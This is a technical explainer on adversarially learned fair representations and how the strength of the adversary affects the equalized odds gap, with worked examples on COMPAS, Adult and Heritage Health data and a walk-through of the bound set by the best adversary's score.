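# Adversarial fair representation learning: how the strength of the adversary affects the equalized odds gap

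## What is a fair representation, and what does the equalized odds gap measure?

A fair representation is a transformed version of data about people that keeps most of the information useful for prediction but makes it hard for a classifier to use membership in a group, such as a sex or a race. The idea comes from algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions about loans, jobs, bail or medical care affect different groups. Deleting the column that records sex or race is not enough, because a classifier can usually reconstruct it from other columns. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this problem to "redundant encodings". A fair representation therefore changes the rest of the record too. The main way to learn one is to train an encoder, the network that produces the representation, against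 an adversary, a second network that is trained to predict group membership from the encoder's output. Whether this leads to fair decisions depends on who uses the representation to make them and on how fairness is defined.

### The data owner and the data user

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, split the work between an impartial party, who maps people's records to new representations, and a vendor, who then trains a classifier on the representations alone. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, adopted this arrangement and called the first party the data owner. In their example from online advertising, the owner sells a dataset to a prediction vendor, who sells predictions to advertisers. The owner cannot control what the vendor trains once the vendor has the data.

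The owner may face an indifferent vendor or an adversarial one. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, so it will use traces of sex in the data only when they help. An adversarial vendor tries to discriminate and will use any trace it can find. Madras and colleagues reason that an owner who has guarded against the adversarial vendor need not worry about the indifferent one, since a vendor that is not aiming at unfairness will not produce more of it than one that is. *FARE* (2022) states the goal most broadly, that any classifier a user trains on the representation should be reasonably fair, even if the user actively aims to discriminate.

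The same problem can arise inside one company. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose leadership wants to share customer data with its engineering, sales and marketing teams, each of which will build its own models. The leadership could ask every team to train fairly on the raw data, but then it would have to audit every model. Having one trusted team clean the data once would take less work. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) calls the trusted team the data producer and the other teams, which receive only the cleaned data, the data users. A third party, the data regulator, wants guarantees about the fairness of the result.

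All of this assumes that the owner does not know what the users will predict. Pouget and colleagues point out that if there is a single task and the owner knows it, the owner could release a finished yes-or-no prediction instead of the representation, and it would score exactly as well on accuracy and fairness. They rightly complain that most comparisons in the field still measure only the task the encoder was trained on. A good published score therefore often describes something closer to one fair classifier than to data that is safe to give away.

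### Three definitions of fairness

Write $X$ for a person's record, $A$ for the sensitive attribute (the group membership that should not affect errors) and $Y$ for the true outcome, for instance whether the person reoffended. $A$ and $Y$ each take the value 0 or 1. The encoder turns $X$, sometimes together with $A$, into the representation $Z$. The user trains a classifier on $Z$, and $\hat Y$ is its prediction. A false positive is a prediction of 1 for somebody whose true outcome is 0, and a false negative is the reverse. Their rates within group $a$ are

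$$\mathrm{FPR}_a = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0, A = a), \qquad \mathrm{FNR}_a = P(\hat Y = 0 \mid Y = 1, A = a).$$

Each group's false positive rate is a fraction of only its members with $Y=0$, and its false negative rate is a fraction of only its members with $Y=1$.

Demographic parity, the aim of Zemel and colleagues, requires the same rate of positive predictions in both groups, whatever the true outcomes. The demographic parity gap is the absolute difference between the two rates. Hardt and colleagues criticize this criterion for two reasons. First, a lender could meet it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will when there is little training data on the second group. Second, it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their base rates, the shares of people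 whose true outcome is 1.

Their alternative, equalized odds, requires $\hat Y$ to be independent of $A$ given $Y$. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The prediction may still correlate with group membership, but only to the extent that the true outcome does.

Equal opportunity is a weaker version of equalized odds that requires equal error rates only among people with the "advantaged" outcome, such as those who repay their loans. Hardt and colleagues code that outcome as $Y=1$, which makes equal opportunity a condition on false negatives. Madras and colleagues code it as $Y=0$, which makes it a condition on false positives, so equal opportunity results from different papers may refer to different errors.

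### From a table of errors to a gap

COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The example below uses the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A medium or high score counts as $\hat Y = 1$ and a new arrest as $Y = 1$.

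| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Of 3,696 Black defendants, 2,174 had a medium or high score, a rate of 0.588. Of 2,454 white defendants, 854 did, a rate of 0.348. The demographic parity gap is therefore 0.240.

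Equalized odds compares the groups separately for each outcome. Among people with no new arrest, the score wrongly flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (0.4485) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (0.2345), a difference of 0.214. Among people with a new arrest, it failed to flag 532 of 1,901 Black defendants (0.2799) and 461 of 966 white defendants (0.4772), a difference of 0.197.

There are two customs for turning this pair of differences into one number. Madras and colleagues add them, which gives an equalized odds gap of 0.411. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, take the larger of the two, which gives 0.214. In what follows "equalized odds gap" means the sum, and "max form" means the larger difference:

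$$\Delta_{\text{sum}} = |\mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1| + |\mathrm{FNR}_0 - \mathrm{FNR}_1|, \qquad \Delta_{\max} = \max\big(|\mathrm{FPR}_0 - \mathrm{FPR}_1|,\ |\mathrm{FNR}_0 - \mathrm{FNR}_1|\big).$$

(Zhao and colleagues write the second difference with true positive rates. Since a true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, the absolute difference is the same.)

The max form is at least half the sum form and at most equal to it, $\tfrac12 \Delta_{\text{sum}} \le \Delta_{\max} \le \Delta_{\text{sum}}$, because the smaller difference lies between zero and the larger one. A max form of 0.10 can thus correspond to a sum anywhere from 0.10 to 0.20. In the COMPAS figures, the two differences are nearly equal, so the max form is close to half the sum. The choice of form can also change which method looks better. Suppose one classifier has differences of 0.10 and 0.10, and another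 has 0.15 and 0. The second has a smaller sum (0.15 against 0.20) but a larger maximum (0.15 against 0.10).

Neither form of the gap shows which group has the higher error rate. In Broward County, false alarms were more frequent for Black defendants and missed cases were more frequent for white defendants, but a gap of 0.411 doesn't show this. Overall accuracy hides even more, because the score was right for 63.8% of the Black defendants and 67.0% of the white defendants, which looks nearly equal.

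Other measures of fairness are also reasonable. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the score with other statistics. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so such a score implied roughly the same chance of a new arrest in both groups. As Zhao and colleagues recount, Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier cannot equalize both this percentage and the two error rates. Choosing equalized odds therefore means prioritizing equal prediction rates across groups for people with the same true outcome.

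### Perfect and useless classifiers

A perfect classifier has $\hat Y = Y$ for everybody. It makes no errors in either group, so all four error rates are zero and the equalized odds gap is zero. Its positive rate in each group, however, is that group's base rate, so its demographic parity gap equals the difference in base rates. Hardt and colleagues count this in favour of equalized odds, since pursuing it does not in principle pull against accuracy. (In practice, accuracy does often fall, and some of the trade-offs are provable.)

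A classifier that always predicts 0 also meets equalized odds. Its false positive rate is 0 and its false negative rate is 1 in both groups, and its demographic parity gap is zero. Predicting by coin toss meets both criteria too. Similarly, an encoder that maps every person to the same point leaves users no information with which to discriminate or predict. A small gap therefore means little unless we also know the classifier's accuracy and the accuracy of a constant guess on the same data.

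A classifier that predicts the same label for everybody can be surprisingly accurate. On the most common test, income prediction on the Adult dataset, about 24.6% of people have the positive label, so predicting 0 for everybody is right about 75% of the time. An ordinary logistic regression with no fairness constraint reaches 85%. That is only about ten percentage points higher, so a method that loses three or four points gives up a large part of the improvement.

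### The three datasets

The Adult dataset is an extract of 48,842 rows from the 1994 US Current Population Survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is usually sex. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, 67.3% of the people are men, and the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so a perfect classifier would have a demographic parity gap of about 0.20.

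The income cut-off makes Adult an unusual test. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the data to its source and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Few women in the data have a positive label, so the false negative rate for women is based on few cases, roughly 560 in a test set of 15,060 if these percentiles hold there. Ding and colleagues then rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and found that moving the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000 changed both the size of the fairness violations and the effect of the remedies. Reaching demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000, which is close to the median income, than near $50,000, so testing on Adult may well make methods look better than they are.

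It is also more than thirty years old, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) classes its prediction task as contrived because hardly anyone needs to predict income from census data. Ding and colleagues offered replacements from the newer American Community Survey, which have become popular but have not displaced the original. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports its main results on 120 tasks from that survey and adds Adult and COMPAS as further checks, while *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses both old datasets alongside a newer income task.

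The COMPAS dataset contains ProPublica's records on defendants from 2013 and 2014. Researchers use it to train new classifiers, with a new arrest within two years as the label and race as the sensitive attribute. Zhao and colleagues give base rates of 0.400 for white and 0.529 for Black defendants, but their "white" group seems to include everyone not recorded as Black. Their 6,172 records, 51.4% of them in the Black group, match a ProPublica sample of the same size that has 3,175 Black defendants and only 2,103 white defendants.

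The label is a worse problem, because equalized odds treats $Y$ as the truth and here $Y$ records arrests. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that re-arrest is a poor proxy for reoffending, with errors that correlate with race because policing varies by place. In an example from *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), living in a heavily policed neighbourhood correctly predicts a new arrest but wrongly suggests a new crime. A classifier could therefore have no equalized odds gap on arrests and still make very unequal errors about offences. Selection also affects the label, since nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released.

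ProPublica also made a processing mistake with people screened after 1 April 2014. It kept 998 who had a new arrest but dropped those who did not, which raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1% (Barenstein 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). The base rates above are probably too high for the same reason. The false positive rates in the worked example are not inflated, because they involve only people without a new arrest. Barenstein found little change in the false negative rates.

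Heritage Health comes from a prize competition on Kaggle and contains insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. The target is the Charlson index, which summarizes a patient's other illnesses to estimate the risk of death in the coming years, and the sensitive attribute is age. Old age is much more closely associated with illness than sex is with income in the American Community Survey. In the versions that Pouget and colleagues prepared, an unconstrained classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.358 on the Charlson task and 0.065 on an income task from the survey.

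Papers use Heritage Health for several different tasks. Madras and colleagues predict whether the index is above zero and split patients at age 70. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) splits them at 60, and *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) uses eight age groups. Moving the split changes who belongs to each group, which changes the base rates and the gap, so Heritage Health figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

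## How does training against an adversary work, and what makes an adversary strong?

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) first developed the method, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, to train a classifier on one kind of data, such as labelled film reviews, and use it on another, such as book reviews, for which they had no labels. They trained the network's internal features so that a second network could not predict from them which kind of data an example came from. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the two kinds of data with two groups of people in order to learn fair representations. Madras and colleagues built LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations) on Edwards and Storkey's model. They changed the adversary's loss and, for equalized odds, added the true label to the adversary's input.

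### Four networks and one objective

Besides the encoder $f$ and the adversary $h$, the full model has a classifier $g$, which predicts $Y$ from $Z$, and an optional decoder $k$, which reconstructs $X$ from $Z$ and $A$. Madras and colleagues use the classifier to represent the indifferent vendor and the adversary to represent the adversarial vendor.

A single objective ties the four together:

$$\min_{f,g,k}\ \max_{h}\ \ \alpha L_C + \beta L_{Dec} + \gamma L_{Adv}.$$

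$L_C$ is the classifier's loss, which is larger when its predictions are worse, $L_{Dec}$ is the reconstruction error, and $L_{Adv}$ is the adversary's score, which is higher when it predicts $A$ better. Training adjusts the encoder, classifier and decoder to make the total smaller, and the adversary to make it larger. The coefficients $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts, and $\gamma$ is the adversarial weight.

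The decoder matters when the owner does not know what users will predict. Without it, the adversarial term removes any information that isn't needed to predict the training label. Madras and colleagues therefore set $\beta = 0$ when they tested the encoder on its own training task and $\beta = 1$ when they tested it on new tasks. For the new tasks they also set $\alpha = 0$, which removes the classifier, because this worked better. The decoder receives $A$ directly, so $Z$ does not have to encode $A$ for reconstruction to succeed.

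Other papers use different letters and signs. Edwards and Storkey weight reconstruction by $\alpha$, the adversary by $\beta$ and the classifier by $\gamma$. Ganin and colleagues call the adversarial weight $\lambda$ and put a minus sign in front of it because their last term is the adversary's loss, not its score.

### One minibatch, step by step

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, the software takes a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch, and computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

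In a made-up minibatch of eight people, each person has a feature $x_1$ that always matches the true outcome and a feature $x_2$ that always matches group membership.

| Number of people | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $Y$ | $A$ | $z$ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Outcome and group are correlated, as they usually are in real data. The encoder produces one number, $z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with both weights starting at 0.5. The classifier's predicted probability that $Y = 1$ is $\sigma(vz)$ and the adversary's predicted probability that $A = 1$ is $\sigma(uz)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Both $v$ and $u$ start at 1. Both networks use the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct answer. The example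 uses $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1.

With this loss, the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to one person's $z$ is $u\,(\sigma(uz) - A)$, the prediction minus the truth, times $u$. For the three people with $z = 1$ and $A = 1$ it is $0.731 - 1 = -0.269$. Multiplying by each feature and averaging over the eight people gives the gradients for the encoder's weights:

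| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's loss | −0.327 | −0.077 |
| Adversary's loss | −0.077 | −0.327 |
| Encoder's total: first row minus $\gamma$ times the second | −0.250 | +0.250 |

A negative gradient means that raising the weight lowers the loss. Raising either $w_1$ or $w_2$, the weight on the group feature, would lower the classifier's loss, because group membership also helps to predict the outcome here. It would also lower the adversary's loss, with $w_2$ having most of the effect. The encoder's update reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient, so $w_1$ rises to 0.525 and $w_2$ falls to 0.475. The classifier's weight $v$ rises to about 1.02 in the same step.

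Next comes the adversary's step, with the encoder held fixed. The encoder's step had raised the adversary's average loss from 0.408 to 0.415. The gradient for $u$ is now −0.195, so $u$ rises to about 1.02 and the loss falls to 0.411. Training then continues with the next minibatch.

The adversarial weight $\gamma$ determines whether $w_2$ increases or decreases. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the total gradient for $w_2$ would be $-0.077 + 0.033 = -0.044$, and the encoder would put more of the group feature into $z$, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. The gradient changes sign at a $\gamma$ of about 0.23.

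LAFTR takes both steps on every minibatch of 64 people. Edwards and Storkey alternate, updating the adversary on one minibatch and the other three networks on the next. (Their printed pseudocode swaps the two sets of parameters in the update lines.) The objective requires the best possible adversary before every encoder step, but Edwards and Storkey consider that unrealistic and describe alternation as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to converge.

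### Gradient reversal

Training can also update both players in one step, using the gradient reversal layer introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes $Z$ forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradients by $-\lambda$ as they flow back from the adversary to the encoder.

In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the gradient reversal layer changes the adversary's gradients from −0.077 and −0.327 to +0.077 and +0.327 before they reach the encoder. Adding the classifier's gradients gives the same totals as before, −0.250 and +0.250. The adversary's weight comes after the layer, so its gradient isn't reversed and the adversary still learns to predict $A$. The only difference is that this weight's gradient is now computed from the old values of $z$, which makes it −0.202 instead of −0.195.

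This lets standard software train the whole model as if it were one network with one loss, but the adversary gets exactly one step for each encoder step. Training the adversary more requires extra passes or a higher learning rate.

In the update rules of Ganin and colleagues, the coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the adversary's own step as well as the reversed gradient, so a small $\lambda$ also makes the adversary learn more slowly. Optimizers such as Adam largely cancel this slowdown because they rescale each step by the size of recent gradients.

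### Testing the encoder with a new classifier

When training ends, the owner needs only the encoder. Madras and colleagues freeze its weights and discard the other networks. They train a new classifier on the representations of people whose data the encoder has not seen, using an ordinary loss with no fairness term. They then measure the classifier's accuracy and equalized odds gap on held-out test data. The original classifier would be a poor test because it was trained together with the encoder, whereas a real user would train a new one from scratch.

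On Adult, LAFTR's encoder, classifier and adversary each had one hidden layer of 8 units, and $Z$ consisted of 8 numbers. The new classifier's hidden layer had only 4 units, half the width of $Z$. This is a weak test, because a user could easily train a larger classifier.

The published gaps also come from a selection process. For each adversarial weight tried, from 0.1 to 4, the team trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved the encoder every 50. They trained seven classifiers from different random starts on each saved version and kept the version with the lowest median sum of error and gap on validation data. Then they trained seven more classifiers on unseen data and reported the medians. An owner could copy this procedure only with labels for the users' task.

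A probe is also a new network trained on the frozen representation, but it predicts $A$ instead of $Y$. On Heritage Health, Madras and colleagues' probe identified patients' age group with 76.1% accuracy from LAFTR's representation, compared with 78.7% from a representation learned without any fairness measure. Always guessing the larger group gives about 74%, so LAFTR removed a good part of the detectable information about age, but not all. The probe's accuracy alone does not determine the equalized odds gap, because a classifier trained to predict illness may or may not use the remaining information.

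### The design in 2026

Recent papers still use the same arrangement, often with much larger encoders. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) includes gradient reversal among its comparison methods for outlining objects in photographs. The adversary takes the encoder's final features, averaged over the image, and predicts gender using hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and a single output. Dropout switches off a random 30% of units during training to limit overfitting. The learning rate is 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.0005 for the adversary. Step sizes in the AdamW optimizer are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the adversary's weights can move about five times as far per update. This partly makes up for the adversary taking only one step per pass.

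The team artificially shrank the training outlines for women to test whether each method would stop the model from copying the error. The adversary did not help. With all the women's outlines shrunk, the accuracy gap between men and women was 12.21 percentage points with the adversary and 12.19 without it. With half of them shrunk, the gap was 3.65 points with the adversary and 3.14 without it.

Two other papers use simpler, linear adversaries, which have no hidden layers. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) trains a model that assigns people to treatments, such as drugs or marketing emails. It alternates updates between the model and the adversary, each with its own Adam optimizer, and the adversary reads the model's last hidden layer. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) attaches its adversary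 to a hate speech classifier through a gradient reversal layer. It raises the adversarial weight gradually over the first 10% of training because adversarial training can be unstable early on.

None of these papers measures the equalized odds gap. Parikh and colleagues compare how well predicted outlines overlap with the true ones, Chen and colleagues compare treatment rates between groups (a measure related to demographic parity), and Talukdar and colleagues compare how well the model's explanations match human ones. The papers show that people still use the design, but they can't show how it affects equalized odds.

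### What makes an adversary strong

An encoder trained against an adversary only has to hide what that adversary can find. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong opponent might still uncover bias in a representation trained against a weak one. Madras and colleagues similarly note that if the adversary is too weak, the data owner will underestimate how unfair a hostile user could be.

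An adversary's strength depends first on its input. An adversary that receives all of $Z$ can detect more than one that receives only the classifier's prediction. Whether it also receives the outcome $Y$ changes what it detects. Suppose training in the example above had brought $w_2$ down to zero. Then $z$ would reveal only the outcome, and any classifier trained on it would meet equalized odds exactly. An adversary without the outcome could still predict the group correctly for six of the eight people, because outcome and group are correlated, and the encoder would still face a penalty. An adversary that received the outcome would predict the group no better with $z$ than without it.

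The adversary's input may also explain the failure in image segmentation. Parikh and colleagues' model is a U-Net, in which the part that draws the outline also receives detailed features from earlier layers. Their adversary received only averages of the last layer's features. Information about gender could therefore reach the output through features that the adversary did not receive, although the paper does not test this.

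The adversary's loss determines which group differences it is trained to detect. When one group is much larger than the other, some losses reward an adversary for always predicting the larger group, even if $Z$ contains a difference it could use to tell the groups apart.

An adversary's capacity is the range of patterns it can represent, which depends on the number and width of its layers. Ganin and colleagues' rule is that the adversary should be able to represent every function that the label predictor can. A linear adversary can be enough when the final decision boundary is linear in the features, as it is in FairITR with two treatments. But a data owner who releases $Z$ does not know what models users will train on it, so the rule gives no upper limit on the capacity the adversary needs. Talukdar and colleagues claim both that their linear adversary suppresses "linearly decodable" information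 about groups and that training makes the representations "demographically invariant", but a linear adversary can support only the first claim.

Several adversaries can be stronger than one, because networks with different random initializations or designs may detect different traces of group membership. *Dampening and Stacking* proposes, as future work, training against a series of increasingly complex adversaries.

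Finally, the adversary needs enough training to use its capacity. Each encoder update changes $Z$, so the adversary is always fitted to a slightly outdated version of it. A large adversary with too few updates may detect less than a small one that has been trained enough. Taking more adversary steps between encoder updates, or raising the adversary's learning rate, reduces the lag.

A stronger adversary does not always improve training, however. Edwards and Storkey found that the encoder receives weak gradients when the adversary is too competent and uninformative ones when it is too incompetent. The toy example with the log loss shows why the gradients become weak. For a person with $z = 1$ and $A = 1$, the adversary's gradient has a size of 0.269 when $u = 1$. If $u$ were 10, the adversary would predict $A = 1$ with near certainty and the gradient would shrink to about 0.0005, so the encoder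 would get almost no signal from the people whose group is easiest to detect.

As a remedy, they suggest skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy is above, say, 90%, and skipping the encoder's when the adversary's accuracy is below 60%. This sometimes improved their results. The lower threshold would do little on Adult, though, because about two thirds of the people in it are men, so an adversary that always guessed "man" would be above 60%.

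### Why a larger weight cannot replace a stronger adversary

The adversarial weight is part of the encoder's objective and is different from adversary strength. It sets how much the encoder gives up to lower the adversary's score, and it doesn't change the adversary's input, loss or capacity. With a weight of zero, a strong adversary would detect group differences, but the encoder would not learn to remove them. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of the wording in papers. Chen and colleagues say that their coefficient controls the "strength" of adversarial debiasing, and Talukdar and colleagues use the word in the same way.

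The reverse case, a weak adversary with a large weight, is the more tempting mistake. The adversary affects the encoder only through its gradient, which with the log loss is

$$\gamma \, u \,(\sigma(uz + c) - A)$$

for each person, where $c$ is a constant that lets the adversary match the sizes of the groups. Suppose that everybody in group 0 has $z = 0$, while half of group 1 has $z = -1$ and the other half has $z = +1$. A linear adversary can only predict that larger values of $z$ make group 1 more likely, or less likely. Both are equally wrong here, so its best choice is $u = 0$. The gradient is then zero whether $\gamma$ is 1 or 1,000.

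The groups are still completely separate. A user's classifier that predicts 1 whenever $z$ is more than 0.5 away from zero would flag everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. If this holds for both true outcomes, the false positive rates are 1 and 0, the false negative rates are 0 and 1, and the equalized odds gap is 2, the largest possible value. An adversary with just two hidden units could compute the distance from zero and detect the difference. Even a modest weight would then push the encoder to remove it.

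In practice, $u$ would drift slightly around zero from one minibatch to the next, and a large weight would magnify this noise. A large weight can also make the encoder discard so much information that hidden group differences disappear, but this lowers accuracy.

Experiments with different weights fit this account. Talukdar and colleagues raised the adversary's weight from 0 to 1, and the gap in explanation quality fell from 0.061 to 0.024, so a larger weight helps while the adversary still has something to detect. Edwards and Storkey plotted the demographic parity gap on Adult against the adversary's share of the combined weight on adversary and classifier. The gap fell roughly in a straight line up to a point, after which more weight had little effect. This plateau would be expected once the encoder has removed everything the adversary can find, but it could have other causes. Too much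 weight did harm in FairITR, which Chen and colleagues tested with weights from 0.01 to 10 on data from a marketing campaign with 64,000 customers. The difference in treatment rates between groups was smallest at 0.05 and generally grew at higher weights, which they attribute to unstable training.

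## Why does the best possible adversary's score cap the equalized odds gap?

An adversary predicts group membership, while a user's classifier predicts something else, such as income. But a classifier with unequal error rates can also serve as an adversary. If it wrongly flags men more often than women, then among people with a negative outcome, a flag is evidence that the person is a man. Madras and colleagues used this observation to prove that the equalized odds gap of any classifier that uses only $Z$ is at most the score of the best possible adversary, provided that the adversary also receives the true label.

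### The adversary's score

The adversary $h$ receives $z$ and $y$ and guesses the group, 0 or 1. For each label $y$, add its success rates in the two groups:

$$s_y(h) = P(h = 0 \mid A = 0, Y = y) + P(h = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y).$$

An adversary that always guesses the same group is right about everybody in that group and nobody in the other, so its $s_y$ is 1. Tossing a coin also gives 1, and perfect guesses give 2. The score adds the sums for the two labels and subtracts the 2 points that blind guessing would earn:

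$$L(h) = s_0(h) + s_1(h) - 2.$$

A useless adversary therefore scores 0 and a perfect one scores 2. Because the score is built from rates within groups, it does not depend on group sizes. LAFTR's training objective for equalized odds is the same number, written as 2 minus the sum of the adversary's average absolute errors in the four combinations of group and label.

The success rate in group 0 is one minus the rate at which the adversary wrongly guesses 1 there. Substituting this gives

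$$L(h) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \big[ P(h = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) - P(h = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) \big].$$

### Turning a classifier into an adversary

Take any classifier $g$ that predicts 0 or 1 from $Z$. For each label, compare how often $g$ predicts 1 in the two groups. If it does so at least as often in group 1, let the adversary copy it for people with that label, $h = g$. Otherwise let the adversary reverse it, $h = 1 - g$. In both cases the label contributes

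$$\big| P(g = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) - P(g = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) \big|$$

to the adversary's score. For $y = 0$ this is the difference in false positive rates. For $y = 1$ it is the difference in true positive rates, and hence in false negative rates. The score of this adversary therefore equals the equalized odds gap of $g$. The best adversary $h^*$ scores at least as high as any other, so

$$\Delta_{\text{sum}}(g) = L(h) \le L(h^*).$$

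In the COMPAS data, Black defendants received medium or high scores more often than white defendants, whether or not they were arrested again. The matching adversary therefore predicts that anyone with a medium or high score is Black and everyone else is white. Among people with no new arrest, it is correct for 44.85% of Black defendants and 76.55% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it is correct for 72.01% and 47.72%. These four rates add up to 2.411, and subtracting 2 gives the adversary's score of 0.411, which equals the gap computed from the error rates.

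The published proof writes out only the case where one group has both higher false positive and higher false negative rates. In that case, the adversary copies $g$ for $y = 1$ and reverses it for $y = 0$. COMPAS is a different case because the adversary copies the score for both labels. Letting the adversary choose, for each label, whether to copy or reverse $g$ covers every case.

The printed equations also contain two slips, neither of which affects the theorem. Equation 12 writes the score as four success rates minus 2. The third should be the rate at which the adversary guesses 0 for people in group 0 with $y = 1$, but the paper prints group 1. As printed, the third and fourth terms always add up to 1, so detecting differences among people with $y = 1$ could not raise the adversary's score. The third term of equation 16 should have $1 - h$ instead of $h$. Creager's doctoral thesis, *Robust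 Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), corrects equation 12 but keeps the slip from equation 16.

The proof assumes only that $g$ depends on $Z$ alone, so the cap holds regardless of how the user trained $g$ or whether they meant to discriminate. The theorem does not cover a user who combines $Z$ with other data, such as names or addresses. It also does not cover a user who predicts a different outcome, because the cap applies to error rates within the label that the adversary received. Groups that look alike among patients with the same Charlson index may still differ among patients with the same diagnosis. Madras and colleagues found smaller gaps on new tasks in their experiments, but their theorem does not guarantee this.

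### The best score is a sum of two distances

An adversary that receives the label can use a separate rule for each label, so it can maximize the two parts of its score separately. For one label, the largest possible value of $P(h = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) - P(h = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y)$ is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of $Z$, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. With $\mathcal{Z}_a^y$ for the distribution of $Z$ among people in group $a$ with label $y$, this gives

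$$L(h^*) = \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{Z}_0^0, \mathcal{Z}_1^0) + \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{Z}_0^1, \mathcal{Z}_1^1).$$

*Fair Normalizing Flows* proves that the best adversary guesses whichever group makes the observed $z$ more probable. When $Z$ takes only a few values, the distance between the two groups' distributions of $Z$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each value.

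The same argument applies to the other measures. The max form is at most the larger of the two distances, and an equal opportunity gap is at most the distance for the one label it uses.

The distances must be measured within each label. Suppose that $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, but that $Y = Z$ in group 0 and $Y = 1 - Z$ in group 1. Ignoring labels, the groups have identical distributions, so the total variation distance is zero. Yet the classifier $g = Z$ is always right in group 0 and always wrong in group 1, so its equalized odds gap is 2. *Fair Normalizing Flows* describes the distance between whole groups as a bound on both demographic parity and equalized odds, and *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) likewise derives bounds on both from a limit on total variation. The whole-group distance is enough to bound demographic parity but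 not equalized odds.

### A representation with three values

Suppose that $Z$ takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with these probabilities:

| | $Z=1$ | $Z=2$ | $Z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y=0$, group 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| $Y=0$, group 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| $Y=1$, group 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $Y=1$, group 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

For $Y = 0$, the probabilities differ by 0.2 at $Z = 1$ and at $Z = 3$, so the distance is 0.2. For $Y = 1$, they differ by 0.2 at $Z = 2$ and at $Z = 3$, so the distance is also 0.2. The best adversary therefore scores 0.4. It can reach this score by guessing group 1 when $Z = 3$ and group 0 otherwise. Its success rates are then 0.8 and 0.4 for $Y = 0$, and 0.5 and 0.7 for $Y = 1$, which add up to 2.4.

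An adversary that can only separate $Z = 1$ from the other two values has a best score of 0.2. For $Y = 0$, it matches the best adversary by guessing group 0 when $Z = 1$. For $Y = 1$, knowing whether $Z = 1$ doesn't help, because both groups have $Z = 1$ with probability 0.2.

A user's classifier that predicts 1 only when $Z = 3$ has false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4 in the two groups, and false negative rates of 0.5 and 0.3. Its gap is 0.4, twice the limited adversary's score. A user need not be hostile to choose this rule. If the four combinations of group and label are equally common, it is the most accurate rule available, right 65% of the time.

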